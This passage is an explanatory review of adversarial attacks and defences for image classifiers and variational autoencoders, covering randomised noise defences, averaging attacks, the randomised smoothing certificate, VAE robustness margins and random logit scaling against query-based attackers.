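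Averaging also helps a white-box attacker. If the model averages the logits from S draws to make its label more reliable, one backward pass through the prediction combines the gradients of all S draws, much as EOT does, which makes the gradient more reliable too.

Gao and colleagues show in a small example that a perfect vote can cancel a defence altogether. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of −1 or +1 depending on the class. The classifier uses the sign of the number as the label, and the attacker moves the number by ε towards the other class. The defence adds normal noise with mean 1 before classification. Retraining then moves the class boundary from 0 to 1 to make up for the shift. With ε = 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 1, their formulas give:

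| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Still correct after attack, among inputs correct before it | Correct after attack, among all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.2% |
| Noise, original boundary | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained boundary | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, majority of many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.2% |

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of initially correct inputs that remain correct under attack. Noise raises this share, but only because it makes the classifier get many of the vulnerable inputs wrong before the attack, so they are not counted. Among all inputs, fewer are correct under attack with noise than without it. The majority vote restores the original classifier and its vulnerability. Gradient noise is not a factor in this example because the attacker always knows which direction to perturb the input.

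The same trade-off appeared in tests on image classifiers. One test used BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations in a row, and decided each label by a vote over 500 predictions. The images came from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the attack's epsilon was 8/255. Training the classifier on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Heavy Gaussian noise also gave much less protection after this kind of training.

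The noise still made the attacker's search harder. On ImageNet, against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, an attack using 1,000 gradients per image had a targeted success rate of 34.8% with one draw per step and 40.3% with ten. Testing with only one draw per step would therefore overestimate the model's robustness.

### Replacing fresh noise with fixed noise

If fresh random draws make a model robust, fixing the draws should make it much less robust. Lucas and colleagues used PGD to attack random and fixed versions of three defences. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once each prediction used five or more noisy copies. For a purifier built on an energy-based model, which moves a noisy image towards more typical ones, the two versions had nearly identical robustness.

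The results for DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, were less clear-cut. Its accuracy under Auto-PGD was 67% with a single noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise. With three patterns, it matched its accuracy with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues infer that most of its robustness comes from the denoising, which needs no randomness.

The 21-point gap between 67% and 88% is harder to interpret. With a single pattern, the attacker has a noiseless gradient and can fit the image to that pattern, so the 67% may understate how well the random model resists. With fresh noise, the attack may have missed images that fool the model on most draws, so the 88% may overstate its resistance. The alternation between three patterns partly supports the second explanation, because an attacker who knew all three could average over them exactly. In Liu and colleagues' tests of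 diffusion purifiers, averaging made the attack much stronger, which also suggests that weak gradients explain some of the gap.

Tramèr and colleagues similarly concluded from the defences they broke that randomness rarely helps unless the design gives a principled reason for it. Randomised smoothing has such a reason, because its noise makes it possible to prove a guarantee of robustness.

### The smoothing certificate

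Suppose a classifier labels an image "frog" on a share p of its noisy copies, where the noise on every pixel value is Gaussian with standard deviation s. If p is above one half, the majority vote cannot change under any perturbation with an l2 norm below

R = s × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is the two-class form of the certificate that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. It also holds with more classes, since a label with over half the votes always wins.

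The formula comes from the worst classifier with share p, which has a flat boundary at a distance of s × Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. Moving the image straight towards the boundary by a distance d lowers the share of "frog" votes to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s), which reaches one half when d = R. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other classifier with the same p can lose more votes over the same distance.

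With s = 0.5 and p = 84.1%, the radius is 0.5. On CIFAR-10, by the conversion given earlier, this guarantees the label only for l-infinity changes of up to about 2.3/255. The usual budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, and to reach it at the same noise level, the classifier would have to classify about 99.975% of the noisy copies as "frog". More noise enlarges the radius at any given p, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p.

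The defender can only estimate p from a sample, which further limits the certified radius. If 100 copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 93.3%, which certifies a radius of 0.75 at s = 0.5. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the certified radius is 1.60, still less than the 1.74 needed for 8/255. Certifying 8/255 therefore requires a very large sample as well as a very consistent classifier.

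Unlike accuracy under PGD, the certificate doesn't depend on a particular attack. It gives a lower bound on robustness, while an attack gives an upper bound, so the true value for an image with a radius of 0.5 may be well above 2.3/255. The certificate applies to the ideal majority vote, which is deterministic. The defender estimates that vote from random draws, which must be independent of the image, so an estimate from fixed noise known to the attacker would not support the guarantee.

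### A margin for variational autoencoders

A VAE adds its noise to the latent code, after the encoder has processed the image. The smoothing certificate does not apply directly, because the encoder may already have turned a faint pixel pattern into a large shift in the code. Camuto and colleagues used the same lemma to derive a margin that accounts for this amplification.

They call a VAE r-robust to a change in the image if its reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within an l2 distance r of the reconstruction from the original mean code. Let p be the probability that this holds when nobody has altered the image. The VAE is then r-robust to every change with an l2 norm below a margin of at least approximately

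σ_min × Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖.

Here σ_min is the smallest spread of any coordinate of the code. J is the matrix of derivatives of the mean code with respect to the pixels, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If ‖J‖ is small, the attacker can move the code only a little, and a large spread makes a small movement hard to distinguish from random variation.

Widening the spread raises the bound only up to a point. For example, suppose ‖J‖ = 0.5, σ_min = 0.2 and p = 95%. The bound is 0.2 × 1.645/0.5 = 0.66. If doubling the spread lowers p to 90%, the bound rises to 1.03. Doubling it again might lower p to 60%, which would cut the bound to 0.41. At p = 50% the bound is zero, because the noise alone ruins the reconstruction half the time.

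The theorem assumes that the encoder is Gaussian with independent noise in each coordinate, and that the reconstruction is already r-robust without an attack. The derivation treats the mean code as a linear function of the pixels for inputs close to the image. It also assumes that the attack changes the mean but not the spread, which Camuto and colleagues justify by showing that most of the damage comes from attacks on the mean.

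The MNIST test of this result used VAEs trained with a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to every spread. With r = 4, the measured margin grew as the constant increased. Raising β, the weight on the divergence term, also widened the spread and reduced ‖J‖, and both changes increased the margin. A very large β destroyed the reconstructions and left no margin.

The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for a classifier that reads the reconstruction. Almost half of the draws may fall outside the distance r, and a reconstruction inside it may still get the wrong label. In tests by Schott and colleagues, l2 changes of at most 1.5 fooled an ordinary MNIST network on over 90% of digits, while the experiments on the VAE margin allowed a distance of 4. The guarantee also covers only a small budget, since even a margin of 1.03 allows l-infinity changes of just 0.037 on MNIST, about an eighth of the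 usual 0.3.

### The challenge and two repairs

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, questioned how much a larger β helps in practice. They made 500 attacked images from Fashion-MNIST, each meant to have the same latent code as a chosen target image. As β rose, the divergence between the original and attacked codes fell, which looks like greater robustness, but the reconstructions of the attacked images still resembled the target more than the original.

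The measure of distance between codes may explain the mismatch. For two normal distributions with the same spread σ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ². A wider spread lowers the divergence even if the attacker moves the mean just as far.

They also attacked NVAE, a much larger VAE with many layers of latent codes, on photographs of faces. When the attack targeted only the top layer, the attacked photographs scored 0.99 against the originals on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Their reconstructions scored 0.25 against the reconstructions of the originals and 0.51 against the reconstructions of the target faces. These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers only changes smaller than the margin, but they show that an attacker can exceed the margin while the image still looks almost the same.

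Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, tried to make the encoder itself less sensitive. An earlier method, the smooth encoder, trains on attacked images so that small changes to the pixels cause only small changes to the code. Running those attacks during training is expensive, so the new method uses images from the VAE's own decoder:

1. The encoder turns a training image into a code z.
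2. The decoder turns z into a new image.
3. The encoder reads the new image and produces a second code, z′.
4. A term in the training loss penalises the distance between z′ and ρz, where ρ is a fixed number close to 1.

In one coordinate the penalty is (z′ − ρz)²/(2(1 − ρ²)), plus a constant. If z = 1 and z′ = 1.5, the quadratic term is 0.95 for ρ = 0.9 and 6.5 for ρ = 0.99, so a value of ρ nearer to 1 enforces consistency more strictly. Cemgil and colleagues report that, without adversarial training, classifiers trained on the resulting codes resist attacks on coloured MNIST digits and on faces. They give no formal guarantee. The penalty applies to images that the decoder can produce, but an attacker may choose an image outside that set.

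*Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) reports that earlier defences for VAEs do not work consistently across datasets. Its method leaves the trained VAE unchanged and corrects the code at test time. A random search starts from the encoder's code for the attacked image and uses the decoder to move towards codes that better explain the image. The idea is that the attack makes the encoder produce an improbable code, but the decoder can still be used to identify a better one.

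They report a significant improvement over the other defences on several datasets, but they assume that the attacker cannot access the correction step. A strict white-box attacker would know about the search and could optimise the image against the corrected code. Their attacker, like the one in the early purifier tests, therefore targets only part of the system. Averaging can remove the uncertainty about individual draws, so any lasting protection from either repair would have to come from a code that moves less or a decoder that corrects it.

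### Attackers who can only send queries

Noise is more likely to help when the attacker cannot see the weights. A score-based attacker sends an image, reads the class scores, changes the image slightly and checks whether the scores have moved in the right direction. Random variation in the scores can hide the effect of a change that helps the attack. Gao and colleagues accept that noise can hinder an attacker with few queries, but warn that an attacker who works out the defence can reproduce it and average over the noise on a local copy.

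Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, propose multiplying all the logits by one random positive number m for each query. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the model's accuracy does too. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the highest probability is 0.51 with m = 0.5 and 0.99 with m = 5. They attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 12.75/255 with up to 10,000 queries per image, and also tested a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the image. The attacks' success rates were:

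| Attack | No defence | Noise on the image | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.48% | 88.42% | 79.36% | 73.03% |
| Bandit | 100% | 54.92% | 25.73% | 1.56% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 79.02% | 59.85% | 43.05% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 60.27% | 18.83% | 17.85% |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.56% | 75.54% | 64.22% | 65.36% |

The noise on the image lowered clean accuracy by 3.44 points, while random scaling did not lower it. Successful NES attacks, which estimate the gradient from score differences, needed on average 1,389 queries with the widest scaling range, compared with 347 without a defence.

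Square Attack fails in a different way, because it keeps only changes that lower the best score so far. Suppose the true class leads by 5 and a query draws the multiplier m = 2, so the attacker records a lead of 10. A better image with a true lead of 4 beats that record only if m is below 2.5. When m ranges from 0.5 to 1,000, this happens on about 0.2% of queries. The search then stalls unless it finds, by chance, an image that changes the label. This fits the low average of 92 queries for its successful attacks.

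To test an attacker who knows about the defence, Dashtbani and colleagues repeated Square Attack with several queries per step and averaged the outputs:

| Defence | 1 query per step | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 40.48% | 50.50% | 55.48% |
| Scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.34% | 41.22% | 42.53% |
| Weaker noise on the image | 56.76% | 77.36% | 82.70% |

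Averaging works well against noise on the image and poorly against random scaling, but an attacker can remove the scaling without averaging. In their threat model, the service multiplies every logit in a reply by the same m and returns the results. The difference of logits ratio does not depend on the scale of the logits, so Square Attack with that loss would receive the same values as from the undefended network, using one query per step. The 42.53% therefore shows how poorly averaging removes a shared factor, and is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who knows the defence. A service that returned rounded probabilities would reveal less, because a large m can make the smaller ones round to zero.

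Random scaling also makes adversarial images harder to find without removing any. It never changes a predicted label, so the same images fool the model with and without it. A white-box attacker can ignore it, and so can one who transfers images from another network. Random scaling makes confidence scores less reliable, raising the expected calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5% on average.

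Deterministic misleading scores can also slow an attacker down. An earlier defence called AAA alters the logits so that the attacker's loss rises and falls like a wave. Ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 45.80% of images against it. Dashtbani and colleagues wrote a version that reverses direction after ten failed steps, and it succeeded on 81.42%, but its successes took an average of 2,946 queries, compared with 115 for the ordinary attack.

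Random scaling does not affect attackers who use only the predicted label. Dashtbani and colleagues note that such attacks usually need thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks need only dozens. A service that can do without confidence scores could limit attackers to label-only attacks by returning only labels, without randomization.
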